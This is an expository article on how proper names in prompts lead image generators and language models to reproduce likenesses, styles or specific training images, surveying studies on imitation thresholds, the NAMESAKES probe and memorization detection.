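# How Proper Names and Cultural References Steer Generative Models Toward Unintended Associations

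## How a model turns a name into an output

A generative model produces text or images in response to a short written request, called a prompt. Image generators learn from pictures paired with text, and language models learn mostly from text. Much of the material for both comes from the web. A name in a prompt therefore adds to the output whatever usually appeared with it in that material, such as a face, a costume, a painting style or a surname. Users often type the name because they want these associations, but sometimes they mean someone or something else and get them anyway.

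A change small enough to look like a typo can determine whether an image generator reproduces a real person's likeness or invents a face. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested four image generators, including SDXL, an open model that Stability AI released in 2023, on the names of public figures and an invented name closely resembling each one. In the paper's opening example, "Jodie Foster" yields a recognizable likeness of the American actress, while "Jolie Fuster", which changes one letter in each word, yields a believable face that belongs to nobody in particular. Nothing in the second picture shows that the face is a guess. The rest of this section explains why by following a name through the model, beginning with the data.

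### Captions written for other purposes

The best-documented collection of training images is LAION-5B. To build it, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022, *LAION-5B*) started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and looked for images with alt text, the line in a page's code that screen readers speak aloud to blind visitors and search engines use to index the page. They threw out very small images and texts of fewer than five characters, then used an existing model, CLIP, to score how well each text matched its image. The scoring removed about 90% of some 50 billion pairs. Of the 5.85 billion that remained, 2.32 billion had English text. Stable Diffusion, the model family that includes SDXL, was trained on subsets of the collection. But Podell, English and colleagues (2023, *SDXL*) say only that they trained SDXL itself on an internal dataset, so nobody outside the company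 can look up how many of its captions name Jodie Foster.

Alt text tends to name things more than it describes them. An editor who posts a photograph of an actress at a premiere will probably type her name and perhaps the title of the film, and leave out the gown, the flash lighting and the sponsor's backdrop. The model is still trained on all of these details paired with her name. Some captions match their images less closely. Search keywords and product tags got through LAION's filter, and Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Images Does It Take?*, show captions naming Mary Lee Pfeiffer, Tom Cruise's mother, beside pictures that do not always include her.

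Some developers now have a second model rewrite the captions, but the names remain. *Z-Image* (2025) describes a captioning model that uses each picture's accompanying information, as well as the picture itself, to identify public figures and landmarks correctly.

### From letters to vectors

An image model cannot use letters directly, so a text encoder first turns the prompt into long lists of numbers called vectors, or embeddings. SDXL has two CLIP-type encoders.

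Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the original CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs. Each training step took N images and their N texts, moved the vectors of the N true pairs closer together, and moved those of the N² − N false pairs apart. Training reinforced any link between words and pictures that helped with this matching, regardless of whether the text described the picture, named someone in it or advertised something beside it.

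The data collection for this training favored famous names by design. Radford and colleagues gathered their pairs by searching for texts that contained one of 500,000 queries, taking up to 20,000 pairs for each. The queries included the titles of Wikipedia articles above a certain search volume, so they would cover a film star's name but not an invented one.

The encoder cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (49,152 entries for CLIP), and looks up a starting vector for each. The two letters matter at this step because a changed letter can swap one token for another or break a familiar word into fragments, and two spellings that look alike need not have similar vectors. The encoder then adjusts the vectors according to context, so "foster" receives a different vector after "Jodie" than after "a". It depends heavily on this context because CLIP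 converts the prompt to lower case before encoding it, which removes the capital F that would show a reader that this Foster is a person.

Newer image models have replaced or supplemented CLIP with other text encoders. In *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trace the change from CLIP to T5, an encoder trained on text alone, and then to the large language models that serve as encoders in FLUX.2. They conclude that image models often need the encoder only to join fragments into words and to convey the order of the words. If they are right, the image model, more than the encoder, determines how a name relates to the rest of the sentence.

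### Forming the picture

SDXL is a diffusion model, which means that it makes a picture by removing noise. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, set out the version on which Stable Diffusion rests. Training takes an image, compresses it into a smaller array of numbers z, and adds a known amount of random noise ε. The network receives the noisy array z_t, the noise level t and the encoded caption c, and has to predict the noise. Training reduces the average squared error

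‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

where ε_θ is the network's prediction. To generate a new picture, the program begins with pure noise and subtracts a portion of the predicted noise, over and over, until an image remains.

When the noise is heavy, the array contains almost no information about the underlying image, and the caption is the best available clue. The network lowers its error by using whatever tends to accompany that caption in the training data. Under a squared error, the best prediction is an average over all the training images that would fit. For a much-photographed actress, those images are similar because the same face recurs. No set of photographs ties "Jolie Fuster" to one face, so the network has to rely on images that accompanied similar words, which may indicate little more than a likely sex, age and ethnicity.

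The words enter the picture through cross-attention. At many points in the network, each location in the half-formed image produces a query vector, and each token of the prompt supplies a key vector and a value vector. With these stacked into the matrices Q, K and V, and with d the length of the query and key vectors, the layer computes

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

The softmax turns the match between a location and each token into positive weights that add up to one, and the location receives the tokens' values mixed in those proportions. Because every weight is positive, even a patch of background gives a name some weight, though it may be very small. In SDXL, Podell and colleagues also feed the network a single vector that summarizes the whole prompt and has no location. Through either route, a person's name can affect parts of the image other than the person's face.

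### Guidance

Predictions made this way follow the prompt rather loosely, and most image generators strengthen them with a method that Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. During training they blank out the caption at random, typically for about one example in ten, so that one network learns to predict both with a prompt and without. During generation the network runs twice at every step, and the sampler combines the results:

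guided prediction = ε(z) + s × (ε(z, c) − ε(z))

Here ε(z) is the prediction without the prompt, ε(z, c) is the prediction with it, and s is the guidance weight. (Ho and Salimans write the same rule as (1 + w) × ε(z, c) − w × ε(z), where s = 1 + w.) A weight of 1 gives ε(z, c) unchanged. Above 1, the sampler moves further in the prompt's direction than it would if it followed the training data. Alper and colleagues ran SDXL with a weight of 7, though some faster models don't use guidance during generation.

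The difference inside the brackets contains everything the prompt changed. If "Jodie Foster" shifts the prediction toward a certain face, studio lighting and a formal dress, the weight multiplies all three shifts, because the formula has no term for what the user had in mind.

A small calculation gives a sense of the strength. With exact predictions, guidance would roughly favour images in proportion to

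p(image) × p(prompt | image)^s

where the second factor is the probability that a given image would carry that prompt as its caption. Suppose that a picture with a basketball in it is twice as likely to carry the caption "Michael Jordan" as an otherwise similar picture without one. At a weight of 1 the caption favours the basketball by a factor of 2. At a weight of 7 the factor is 2⁷, or 128. A user who wanted a plain portrait now has to argue the ball out of the picture.

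Real networks follow that expression only approximately, as Ho and Salimans point out, so the 128 is only an illustration. Later theory supports the general direction. In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) exactly solved a simplified case in which several clusters of images fit the prompt and one broad cloud represents images in general. Guidance multiplies each cluster's distance from the centre of the cloud by the weight, which exaggerates whatever is peculiar to the prompt. It also draws the results toward a single typical image, up to a limit. *Stage-wise Dynamics of Classifier-Free Guidance in Diffusion Models* (2025) traces part of the loss of variety to the early steps, where guidance suppresses the weaker clusters. When a name has two bearers, the less photographed one may drop out before the picture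 has any detail.

### Names in a language model

A language model learns from text alone. Its basic training task is to predict the next token from all the tokens before it. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. To write, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

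After "Jodie", web text often continues with "Foster", and also with "Comer" or "Whittaker", the surnames of two British actresses. A model therefore gives these surnames far more probability than an arbitrary word. It needs no stored facts about the three women to do this, only the pattern of which words follow which. Earlier words also change the probabilities. In a paragraph about *The Silence of the Lambs*, in which Foster starred, her surname becomes by far the most likely next word, while after "my neighbour Jodie" a verb should be more likely.

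Once a name appears in the text, the model conditions every later token on it, so the name can change the probability not only of a surname but also of a profession, a city or an adjective several sentences later. The further training that turns a language model into an assistant starts from these probabilities and changes them.

### Copying, imitating and inventing

What a name brings out of an image model can stand in quite different relations to the training data.

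Memorization is the reproduction of a specific training item, nearly unchanged. For example, a prompt with an actress's name might return a particular press photograph, with the same pose and crop. *Multi modal Identity Extraction* (2025) notes that earlier attacks used short, nondescript prompts to recover pixel-for-pixel copies of training images from image generators. Sometimes a single word in the prompt, called a trigger token, has a disproportionate effect on whether the copy appears.

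In imitation, the model produces a new picture with a recognizable person, character or style that it has learned. Verma and colleagues give Van Gogh's style as an example. A model that has learned this style can apply it to a car park, which Van Gogh never painted, and a viewer will still recognize the style as his. The likeness of Jodie Foster is also imitation, provided it isn't a copy of an existing photograph. Alper and colleagues call her case "identity memorization", which is a little confusing because the model can place the face it has retained in new pictures.

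Jolie Fuster's portrait is an example of identity fabrication, in which a model that has not learned to link a name to a particular face invents a plausible one from what the name suggests about the person. The result can look as finished as an imitation, so someone who has never seen the real person cannot tell from one picture whether the model imitated a face or invented one. If a real Jolie Fuster exists, the face in the portrait is not hers.

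These differences affect what can go wrong and what a remedy has to remove. A developer might stop a model from copying a photograph by deleting duplicates of that photograph from the training data. This will not remove a style learned from thousands of separate paintings, and a fabricated face has no single source to delete.

### When an association is unintended

Whether an association is unintended depends on what the user wanted, so the same output can be right for one user and wrong for another. Alper and colleagues mention that "Michael Jordan" is the name of both a famous basketball player and a well-known machine learning researcher. A picture of the player would suit a sports fan but not a conference organizer who needs a portrait of the researcher, even if both used the same prompt and model.

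For the opening pair of names, too, the right output depends on what the user means. An invented face suits a novelist who has made up a character called Jolie Fuster, but not a film fan who half remembers the spelling of the actress's name. The training data cannot settle which meaning the user intended. On the web, "Michael Jordan" may well refer most often to the player, so a model that draws him has reproduced its data faithfully but still missed what the organizer meant.

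Researchers therefore can't count unintended associations from outputs alone. They first have to decide what each prompt is supposed to mean, and a different decision can turn the same output from a failure into a success.

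## How often a model must see a person or style before the name works

An image generator can draw Jodie Foster because it trained on many pictures of her labeled with her name. The number it needs matters to someone with a few dozen photographs online, who may want to know whether a stranger can type their name and get their face. It also matters to developers, who have to decide which names to test before releasing a model. Researchers have counted the pictures of people in training data they can search and compared those counts with the generated images. When the training data is secret, they have had to look for evidence in the generated faces alone.

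### Frequency as a predictor

An early large count mostly covered ordinary things. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, took 4,029 concepts from standard tests, such as goldfish, abbeys and tooth-brushing, and counted how often each occurred in five collections of captioned images. A pair counted only if the caption contained the word and an image-tagging program also found the thing in the picture. They then compared the counts with the performance of 34 models, of which 10 were versions of CLIP and 24 were image generators. Performance rose with the logarithm of the count:

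performance ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of matching pairs)

where a and b are constants that differ between models and tests. Going from 1,000 pairs to 10,000 therefore helped only about as much as going from 100 to 1,000, although it took ten times as many additional pictures. For CLIP models, the relationship survived the removal of the 50 million training samples most similar to the tests. It also held for models trained entirely on synthetic pictures and captions.

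The evidence for image generators was weaker. The main measure was an automatic score for how attractive the pictures looked, which doesn't reliably show whether they depict the right thing, and existing human ratings did not follow the trend consistently. Udandarao and colleagues therefore ran a small study of how well a model drew named people. They chose 360 people with a range of name counts from roughly 10,000 whose names they had found in the captions of one LAION subset, and had Stable Diffusion 1.4 draw a "headshot" of each. Six volunteers compared the results with reference photographs, scoring a match as 1, a partial match as 0.5 and a failure as 0. The average score again rose with the logarithm of the count.

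A line of this kind predicts only that Jodie Foster's likeness will be better than that of an actress with a tenth as many pictures, and it has no point at which a name begins to work.

### The imitation threshold

Verma and colleagues tried to find the imitation threshold, which they define as the smallest number of training images of a person or style with which a model, given the name, produces a recognizable likeness. For Van Gogh's style, the threshold is the smallest k for which a model whose training data contains exactly k images of his paintings produces pictures recognizably in that style.

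To measure this threshold directly, a researcher would have to train the same model repeatedly, changing only how often an artist appears in the training data. Even an efficient search, which halves the remaining range each time, would need about 17 models to cover counts up to 100,000. Verma and colleagues estimate that this would cost about $10 million for one artist.

The researchers therefore compared different people within an already trained model. A minor actor with 50 pictures in the training data stands in for a star who also had only 50 in a hypothetical training run. They assembled four sets of 400 names (celebrities, politicians, classical artists and modern artists) and tested four models whose training data they could search.

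To count the images of each person or artist, Verma and colleagues found the captions that mentioned the name and tried to download up to 100,000 of the matching images, about a quarter of which had disappeared from the web. They then checked whether the person was in each picture, using a face-recognition model that turns a face into a vector. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In a set of hand-checked reference photographs, average similarity was at most 0.36 between different people and at least 0.56 for the same person, so they set the threshold for a match at 0.46. For artists, they discarded pictures that were not artworks and then works in somebody else's style.

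On average, only about 60% of the images whose captions contained a name showed the person or style, so counting captions alone would overstate how many relevant images a model was trained on. Udandarao and colleagues had found a related problem with ordinary concepts. In 5% to 36% of image-caption pairs, depending on the dataset, the caption and image shared none of the tracked concepts.

To score each name, Verma and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures, 200 from each of five prompts such as "Close-up headshot of X", and measured their similarity to the ten training images that resembled them most. They left out the other training images because a model may learn only one version of a face. For example, the training pictures of Samuel L. Jackson vary widely in age, hair and beard, but the generated ones showed him middle-aged and bald, with little or no beard. Comparing these with every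 photograph of him would have lowered the score even though the likeness was good.

Finally, they put the names in order of their counts and ran an algorithm that finds where the average of a sequence shifts. They took the first shift as the threshold, repeated the calculation 1,000 times on random subsets of the names, and averaged the results. These are the estimates, in numbers of training images:

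| Model | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical artists | Modern artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion model (LAION-400M) | 626 | 449 | 416 | 412 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 399 | 284 | 304 | 208 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 371 | 302 | 302 | 212 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 617 | 385 | 330 | 292 |

Verma and colleagues summarize the range as 200 to 700 images, but the individual estimates are imprecise. The estimate of 399 for celebrities varied by about 85 from one subset to another. An appendix lists the threshold for politicians as 234 for both Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5, while the table lists 284 and 302.

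Human judgments broadly agreed with the automatic scores. Fifteen people rated 100 generated pictures of 40 celebrities, half of them below the threshold. Their judgments of whether the likeness had succeeded matched the threshold's prediction 82.5% of the time. For 20 art styles, a single art expert's judgments matched 95% of the time.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

One person can stand in for another only if people with equal image counts are interchangeable. Verma and colleagues tested this on pairs of names whose counts differed by fewer than ten images. The average difference in score was below 0.01 in every set. That average is weaker evidence than it seems because positive and negative differences cancel out, but Verma and colleagues also plot the individual differences and describe them as very small.

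Stable Diffusion 1.1 does not produce the likeness of Cacee Cobb, an American television personality, even though the data contains 706 pictures of her, well above the threshold. She is alone in only six of them. When a caption names one person but the picture shows four, the model has little information about which face belongs to the name. Such group pictures explained about 20% of the cases in which a person's likeness was worse than their image count predicted. They may also explain why the model needs more images of celebrities than of politicians, who had about twice as many pictures of themselves alone.

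Cobb's case is also relevant to the assumption that every image of a person contributes equally. To check this assumption, Verma and colleagues further trained (fine-tuned) an existing model on 20 random selections of 400 photographs for each of five politicians. The scores hardly changed between selections, with standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.03 around averages of 0.30 to 0.38. But any two random selections of 400 will contain a similar mix of good and bad photographs, so the test could not show whether a model learns more from a portrait than from a group shot.

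The remaining assumption is that no other factor affects both the number of training images of a person and how closely the generated images resemble them. The test of this assumption was the most ambitious and came closest to the unaffordable experiment. Verma and colleagues picked ten politicians who became prominent after the training data was collected, among them Javier Milei, the president of Argentina. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on between 50 and 800 pictures of each politician, mixed with random images to make a total of 10,000. With 250 pictures, the new politicians reached the target score of 0.26, which was the average for politicians above the estimated threshold of 234 images.

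The two numbers are close, but the conditions were very different. In the fine-tuning experiment, one picture in 40 showed the politician. In the original training data, 234 pictures out of 2.3 billion is about one in ten million. The agreement may therefore be partly luck, and it does not show how a model trained from scratch would behave.

The intermediate scores also cast doubt on the idea of a threshold. The average score was 0.07 with 50 images, 0.16 with 100, 0.21 with 200, 0.29 with 400 and 0.34 with 800. Each doubling added between 0.05 and 0.09, with no unusual jump near 250. This is close to the straight line on a logarithmic scale that Udandarao and colleagues found. An algorithm that looks for a shift in the average can find one even when scores climb steadily. The evidence fits a gradual improvement that people begin to notice at a few hundred images at least as well as it fits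 a sudden change.

Counting pictures by name can also miss those filed under another spelling. The actress Thandiwe Newton appears to have only 172 pictures, yet the model draws her well, scoring 0.26 when people with similar counts scored 0.01 and 0.04. For most of her career she was credited as "Thandie Newton", and that spelling adds 12,177 pictures. The text encoder gives the two spellings almost the same vector, with a cosine similarity of 0.96, so the model can use what it learned from one when a user types the other. The one-letter change made little difference here, but "Jodie Foster" and "Jolie Fuster" produced different people. A low count for one spelling therefore doesn't guarantee that a name is safe.

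Another gap is pictures whose captions omit the person's name. In a random sample of 100,000 images, face recognition found Abraham Lincoln in 52, but only one of their captions mentioned him. Verma and colleagues report the other 51 as a negligible 0.051% of the sample, but they are nearly all of the pictures of Lincoln. Some of the matches may be mistakes, and a model learns little about a name from pictures captioned without it, so the omission probably affects the threshold less than those proportions suggest.

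### Testing a name without the training data

This counting is impossible when a developer keeps the training data private. Alper and colleagues designed *NAMESAKES* for that situation. It contains 1,269 public figures from English Wikipedia, each with a photograph and a fame score, which is the logarithm of their page's view count. Page views are very uneven, so the researchers sampled across levels of fame to include obscure people as well as famous ones.

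A program made the invented names, called perturbed names, by replacing each part of a real name with the most similarly spelled one it could find in a large pool, keeping the first letter. "Diana Ross" became "Dyana Rossi". None of the perturbed names belongs to anyone in the list of about 190,000 Wikipedia biographies that the sample came from, so a model is unlikely to have learned a face for them.

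For every name, Alper and colleagues generated k = 4 pictures with the prompt "a picture of the person" followed by the name. A face-recognition model turned the faces into vectors e₁ to e₄, each of length 1, and the Wikipedia photograph into another, e_gt. The direct measure of whether the model has the right face is reference similarity, the average cosine similarity between the generated faces and the photograph:

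s_gt = (1/k) Σ eᵢ · e_gt

An auditor may have no photograph, so the other two measures use only the generated pictures. Dispersion is the average squared distance of the faces from their mean, ē:

δ = (1/k) Σ ‖eᵢ − ē‖²

Real face vectors have 512 numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose a model draws a name four times and the faces have the vectors (1, 0), (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, 0.6). Their mean is (0.9, 0.3). Each face differs from the mean by 0.1 in one coordinate and 0.3 in the other, so every squared distance, and therefore the dispersion, is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. If the last two faces were (0, 1) instead, the mean would be (0.5, 0.5) and the dispersion would be 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. Four faces with nothing in common, whose vectors are all at right angles, would have a dispersion of 0.75. On SDXL-Base, the standard version of SDXL, the perturbed names had an average dispersion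 of 0.58.

A low dispersion suggests that the model has a particular face for the name. It could also mean that the model draws the same generic face for everyone. Centroid similarity is meant to detect this. It scales the mean face to length 1, which gives ê = ē/‖ē‖, and looks for the closest match among the mean faces of all the other names:

s_cen = max ê · ê′

where ê′ runs over the other names. A high value means that at least one other name yields nearly the same face, which should not happen if the model has learned the face of one particular person.

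### What fame predicts

The models produced closer likenesses of more famous people. The correlation between fame and reference similarity ranged from 0.36 to 0.53, depending on the model. Squared, these figures mean that fame accounts for about 13% to 28% of the variation in likeness, so it helps predict likeness across a group of names but is a poor guide to any single name. Page views, the measure of fame, are also only an indirect proxy for the number of training pictures. Alper and colleagues used page views from January 2026, but a model from 2023 cannot have been trained on many photographs of someone who became famous in 2025.

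Together, dispersion and centroid similarity explained 58% of the variation in reference similarity on SDXL-Base and 33% to 44% on the other three models. Alper and colleagues also used the two measures to distinguish real names from perturbed ones. They report the results as AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random real name above a random perturbed one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

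| Model | All names | More famous half | Less famous half |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Base | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Flux1-Dev | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Flux1-Schnell | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.68 |

For the least famous tenth, the AUC was between 0.41 and 0.56, which is close to guessing, so these models treat real names that few people look up much like invented ones.

The figures for the less famous half are harder to interpret. Some of these people are well enough known for a model to have learned their faces, but the perturbed names may also be easy to spot for reasons unrelated to memory. For example, "Katie Holmes" became "Kathie Holes", which contains an ordinary English word. The two SDXL models also failed to draw a usable face in about 6% of pictures for perturbed names, compared with under 2% for real ones. Alper and colleagues dropped the affected pairs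 and acknowledge that a perturbed name can suggest a different demographic group. The near-chance result for the most obscure people suggests that such effects are modest.

The Flux models, which Black Forest Labs released in 2024, reproduced celebrities less faithfully than the SDXL models. For the American actress Casey Wilson, reference similarities were above 0.37 for the SDXL models and below 0.07 for the Flux models. Forum users have speculated that the developer rewrote the training captions or deliberately removed personal names from them. Either could weaken the link between names and faces, but rewriting might not, because some captioning models keep public figures' names. Without the training data, outsiders cannot tell whether either explanation is right.

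Dispersion is also a weaker signal on Flux. On its own, it explained 55% of the variation in reference similarity on SDXL-Base but only 22% on Flux1-Dev and 14% on Flux1-Schnell. Alper and colleagues suggest that this is because models tuned for attractive pictures, and those compressed to run in a few steps, vary less from one picture to the next. If a model tends to draw similar faces for everybody, four similar faces for one name are weaker evidence that they resemble the real person.

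### What an unknown name yields

Alper and colleagues generated several faces for each of a few unfamiliar names and blended them to see what a model relies on when it invents a face. They used a separate face generator to convert each picture into a code, averaged the codes and turned the average back into a face. The pictures for a name such as "Gertrude Schwartz" or "Mehmet Demir" showed different people, but the name gave them a shared apparent sex, age and ethnicity, which were clear in the blended face.

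Names reveal some traits more reliably than others. *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) tested models that interpret text and images, giving them only the usernames and display names of social media users. The models were right about gender 94% of the time, race or ethnicity 69%, and age group 35%. They often confused Hispanic with White users, and according to the paper, many people from other backgrounds use English-style names.

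Guessing traits is a different task from drawing a face, but an image generator has only the same weak evidence about a stranger's age, so it will probably draw whatever age it draws when a prompt doesn't specify one. According to *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), all the image generators tested overrepresented people under 40 when the prompt gave no demographic details, and most overrepresented people who looked White. Hunyuan, a Chinese model, instead drew Asian faces about 90% of the time. The two studies suggest that a fabricated portrait will usually get the person's sex right, will often get the ethnicity wrong and will tend to look too young. Nobody seems to have tested this directly on unknown names.

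A consistent face can also belong to an invented person. *MagicNaming* (2024) started from the vectors that a text encoder gives to the names of celebrities in LAION-5B and learned to produce new vectors of the same kind. Each new vector, when inserted into a prompt for SDXL, produced a recognizable person who looked the same from picture to picture, although the model had never trained on that person under any name. When a user types an ordinary unknown name, the faces vary because the name's vector does not specify a particular face. An auditor who looked only at how much the faces vary would classify a consistent invented face as memorized.

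### Where the measurements are weakest

All eight models in the two main studies are open and date from 2024 or earlier. Verma and colleagues warn that their thresholds may not hold for larger models or models trained on more data. The probe from Alper and colleagues needs only the pictures, so it could run on a closed commercial generator, but they did not try one.

The names are unrepresentative too. Of the 1,269 people in *NAMESAKES*, 938 are White and 757 are men, by the paper's estimate, because English Wikipedia covers White people and men more heavily. The dataset measures fame among readers of English, so a singer known to millions in Indonesia could count as obscure despite having thousands of captioned photographs online.

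Both studies also depend on face recognition, which is less accurate for some groups. Verma and colleagues stopped using the popular model FaceNet after early experiments produced very different imitation scores for different groups. In their comparison, FaceNet mistook two different people for the same person 14% of the time for White men and 36% for Black women. The better models made fewer such errors, but a gap remained.

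The bias also appears in the *NAMESAKES* results. When crowdworkers judged whether SDXL-Base produced good likenesses, their ratings correlated with reference similarity at 0.74 for White people, 0.44 for Black people and 0.36 for Asian people. A low score for an Asian actor may therefore reflect measurement error as much as a failure of the image model. However, the bias does not affect every result in the same direction. On SDXL-Base, real and perturbed names were easiest to separate for Black public figures, with an AUC of 0.96, though the sample was small.

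Neither method works when two people share a name. Alper and colleagues compare each name with one photograph, so if the photograph for "Michael Jordan" showed the machine learning researcher, a model that drew the basketball player would appear to have fabricated a face. A model that alternated between the two men would have a high dispersion, as if it had learned neither. The face filter that Verma and colleagues use would exclude the player's pictures from the researcher's count, but those pictures were still in the training data under the same name. The model might never draw the researcher even if the training data included 500 photographs of him, enough to pass most of the estimated thresholds.

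## Why some prompts reproduce a particular training image

For a few prompts, an image generator reproduces a training image instead of making a new one. When prompted with "Ann Graham Lotz", the name of an American evangelist, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced the portrait from her Wikipedia page almost unchanged. The portrait's caption in the training data was "Living in the light with Ann Graham Lotz". *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) reports this copy as a result of a large search for memorized images.

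### How the copies came to light

Nasr and colleagues started with the 350,000 training images that had the most near-duplicates. They used each image's caption as a prompt and generated 500 pictures from it, 175 million in all. Different starting noise usually gives a different picture, so ten or more nearly identical pictures out of 500 suggested a memorized image. The researchers then compared these candidates with the training images. They calculated the square root of the average squared difference between pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, and counted anything up to 0.15 as a copy. The Lotz portrait scored 0.031. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02.

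By this measure the search found 94 copies, and checking the top candidates by eye raised the total to 109. That is fewer than one for every 3,000 captions, even though the researchers had picked captions that were likely to produce copies. A recognizable person was the main subject of 58% of the copies. Most of the rest were products for sale, logos and posters.

The measure deliberately excludes imitation. The prompt "A Photograph of Barack Obama" produced an unmistakable picture of Obama, but the closest training images were at a distance of more than 0.3, so the measure did not count the picture.

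Nasr and colleagues also tested Imagen, a larger Google model with private training data, and extracted 23 images using its 1,000 most duplicated prompts. This rate isn't directly comparable to Stable Diffusion's, which was far lower, because the Stable Diffusion search covered many more prompts, including those for images with fewer duplicates. A second test allows a better comparison. The researchers tried to extract unusual images, very different from anything else in the training data. Imagen reproduced 3 of the 500 they tried, all of which appeared only once in its data, while Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000.

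All of these prompts were training captions, which ordinary users rarely type. In *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) therefore ran 100,000 real user prompts through Stable Diffusion 2.1. They compared the results with about 400 million training images using SSCD, a model built to detect copied pictures, which gives identical images a similarity of 1. About 1.2% of the outputs scored above 0.5, the level at which the researchers suspected copying. The true rate could be higher, because they searched only about 40% of the training data, or lower, because some matches were plain textures. One user asked for a flower made of fire in the style of the illustrator Artgerm, and the output matched a training image whose caption was about orchids and credited someone else.

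### Duplicates and distinctive captions

A model trained on the same image hundreds of times can lower its error by learning that image in detail. Most of the copies found in Stable Diffusion 1.4's output had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data, though Nasr and colleagues point out that they had searched specifically for duplicated images.

Duplication of an image in the training data is, on its own, a poor predictor of whether a model will reproduce it. Somepalli and colleagues identified about 50 groups, each with at least 250 nearly identical images, and prompted Stable Diffusion 1.4 with captions from each group. The model produced close copies only for groups whose captions also resembled one another.

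Somepalli and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on small sets of images and changed only the captions. The model copied least when every image had the same caption, "An image", and most when each image had its own description. Captions made of six random tokens were just as distinctive as real descriptions but led to less copying, so captions seem to cause the most copying when they both single out an image and relate to what is in it. The researchers compare such captions to keys. In another experiment, they duplicated images together with their captions, and copying rose with the number of duplicates. When they instead gave each duplicated image 20 different captions, copying fell as the number of duplicates increased.

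These results suggest why a famous name usually leads to imitation rather than a copy of a particular photograph. Thousands of different photographs share the name "Jodie Foster", so the name alone doesn't single out any of them. A lesser-known person's name may occur mostly beside one publicity portrait that many websites have reused, often with the same headline. A prompt with that name is much more likely to reproduce the portrait, even though the model has seen far fewer pictures of the person.

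In a larger search, Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, also found that images Stable Diffusion 1 copied exactly were more likely than other heavily duplicated images to have duplicates with the same caption. The study distinguishes exact copies of the prompt's own training image from "retrieval" copies, which match a training image with a different caption. In a "template" copy, most of the picture matches but one region varies, as can happen when a furniture shop uses the same photograph for every color of carpet.

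| Model | Duplicates removed before training? | Exact | Retrieval | Template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | No | 71 | 37 | 45 |
| RealisticVision (based on Stable Diffusion 1) | No | 90 | 15 | 32 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| DeepFloyd IF | Yes | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Midjourney 4 | Unknown | 2 | 5 | 8 |

The models trained without duplicates made few exact copies but still made template copies, probably because the carpet pictures differ enough from one another that the filter did not remove them. The low counts for DeepFloyd IF and Midjourney are less informative because Webster tested both models only on prompts selected with Stable Diffusion 1, and entered about 100 of these into Midjourney by hand. A search designed for either model might have found more copies. Webster also released 500 prompts for Stable Diffusion 1, and most of the later research relies on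 them.

### How a prompt overrides the noise

With an ordinary prompt, the starting noise has a large influence on the layout and colors of the picture. With a memorized prompt it hardly matters. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, reasoned that the prompt must be pulling unusually hard, and measured the pull directly. Their score is the size of the difference that classifier-free guidance multiplies, averaged over T steps:

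d = (1/T) Σ ‖ε(z_t, c) − ε(z_t)‖

Here ε(z_t, c) is the noise prediction with the prompt and ε(z_t) is the prediction without it. A large d suggests memorization. The researchers tested the score on Stable Diffusion 1 with Webster's 500 prompts and 2,000 others that they assumed were not memorized. The score separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.960 using one picture and the first step, and 0.999 using 32 pictures and ten steps. Checking 32 finished pictures for repeated results gave an AUC of 0.940 at best and took 79 seconds, while the single-step test took 0.2 seconds.

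It may seem odd that the first step reveals so much, since the array is still pure noise. Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, explain it by converting each noise prediction into the finished image that it implies. Without the prompt, pure noise gives no clue to the image, so the best guess is the average of all the training images, μ. With a memorized prompt, the guess is already close to one training image, x*. Guidance with weight s combines them into approximately

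μ + s × (x* − μ)

Suppose that one number in the compressed image averages 0 across the training data and is 0.2 in the memorized image. At a weight of 7.5, the guided guess is 1.5. This overshoots 0.2 but still pushes the half-formed picture toward the memorized image. At the next step, the network's prediction without the prompt starts from this altered picture, so it can also begin to shift toward that image. Once both predictions equal the memorized image, x*, their difference is zero and the guided guess is also x*.

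The derivation assumes that the network always makes the best possible prediction. Real networks do not, but measurements on Stable Diffusion 1.4 were consistent with the derivation. From the first step, the network's guesses for memorized prompts were closer to the paired training images than its guesses for other prompts. Kim and colleagues also tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 and RealisticVision.

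The overshoot can leave visible damage. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Broken Memories* that memorized pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 often look broken when the program uses the model's default method for choosing its steps. The steps for these pictures were larger than any the model takes for normal prompts. Forcing the steps back into the normal range eliminated the copies in their tests on that model.

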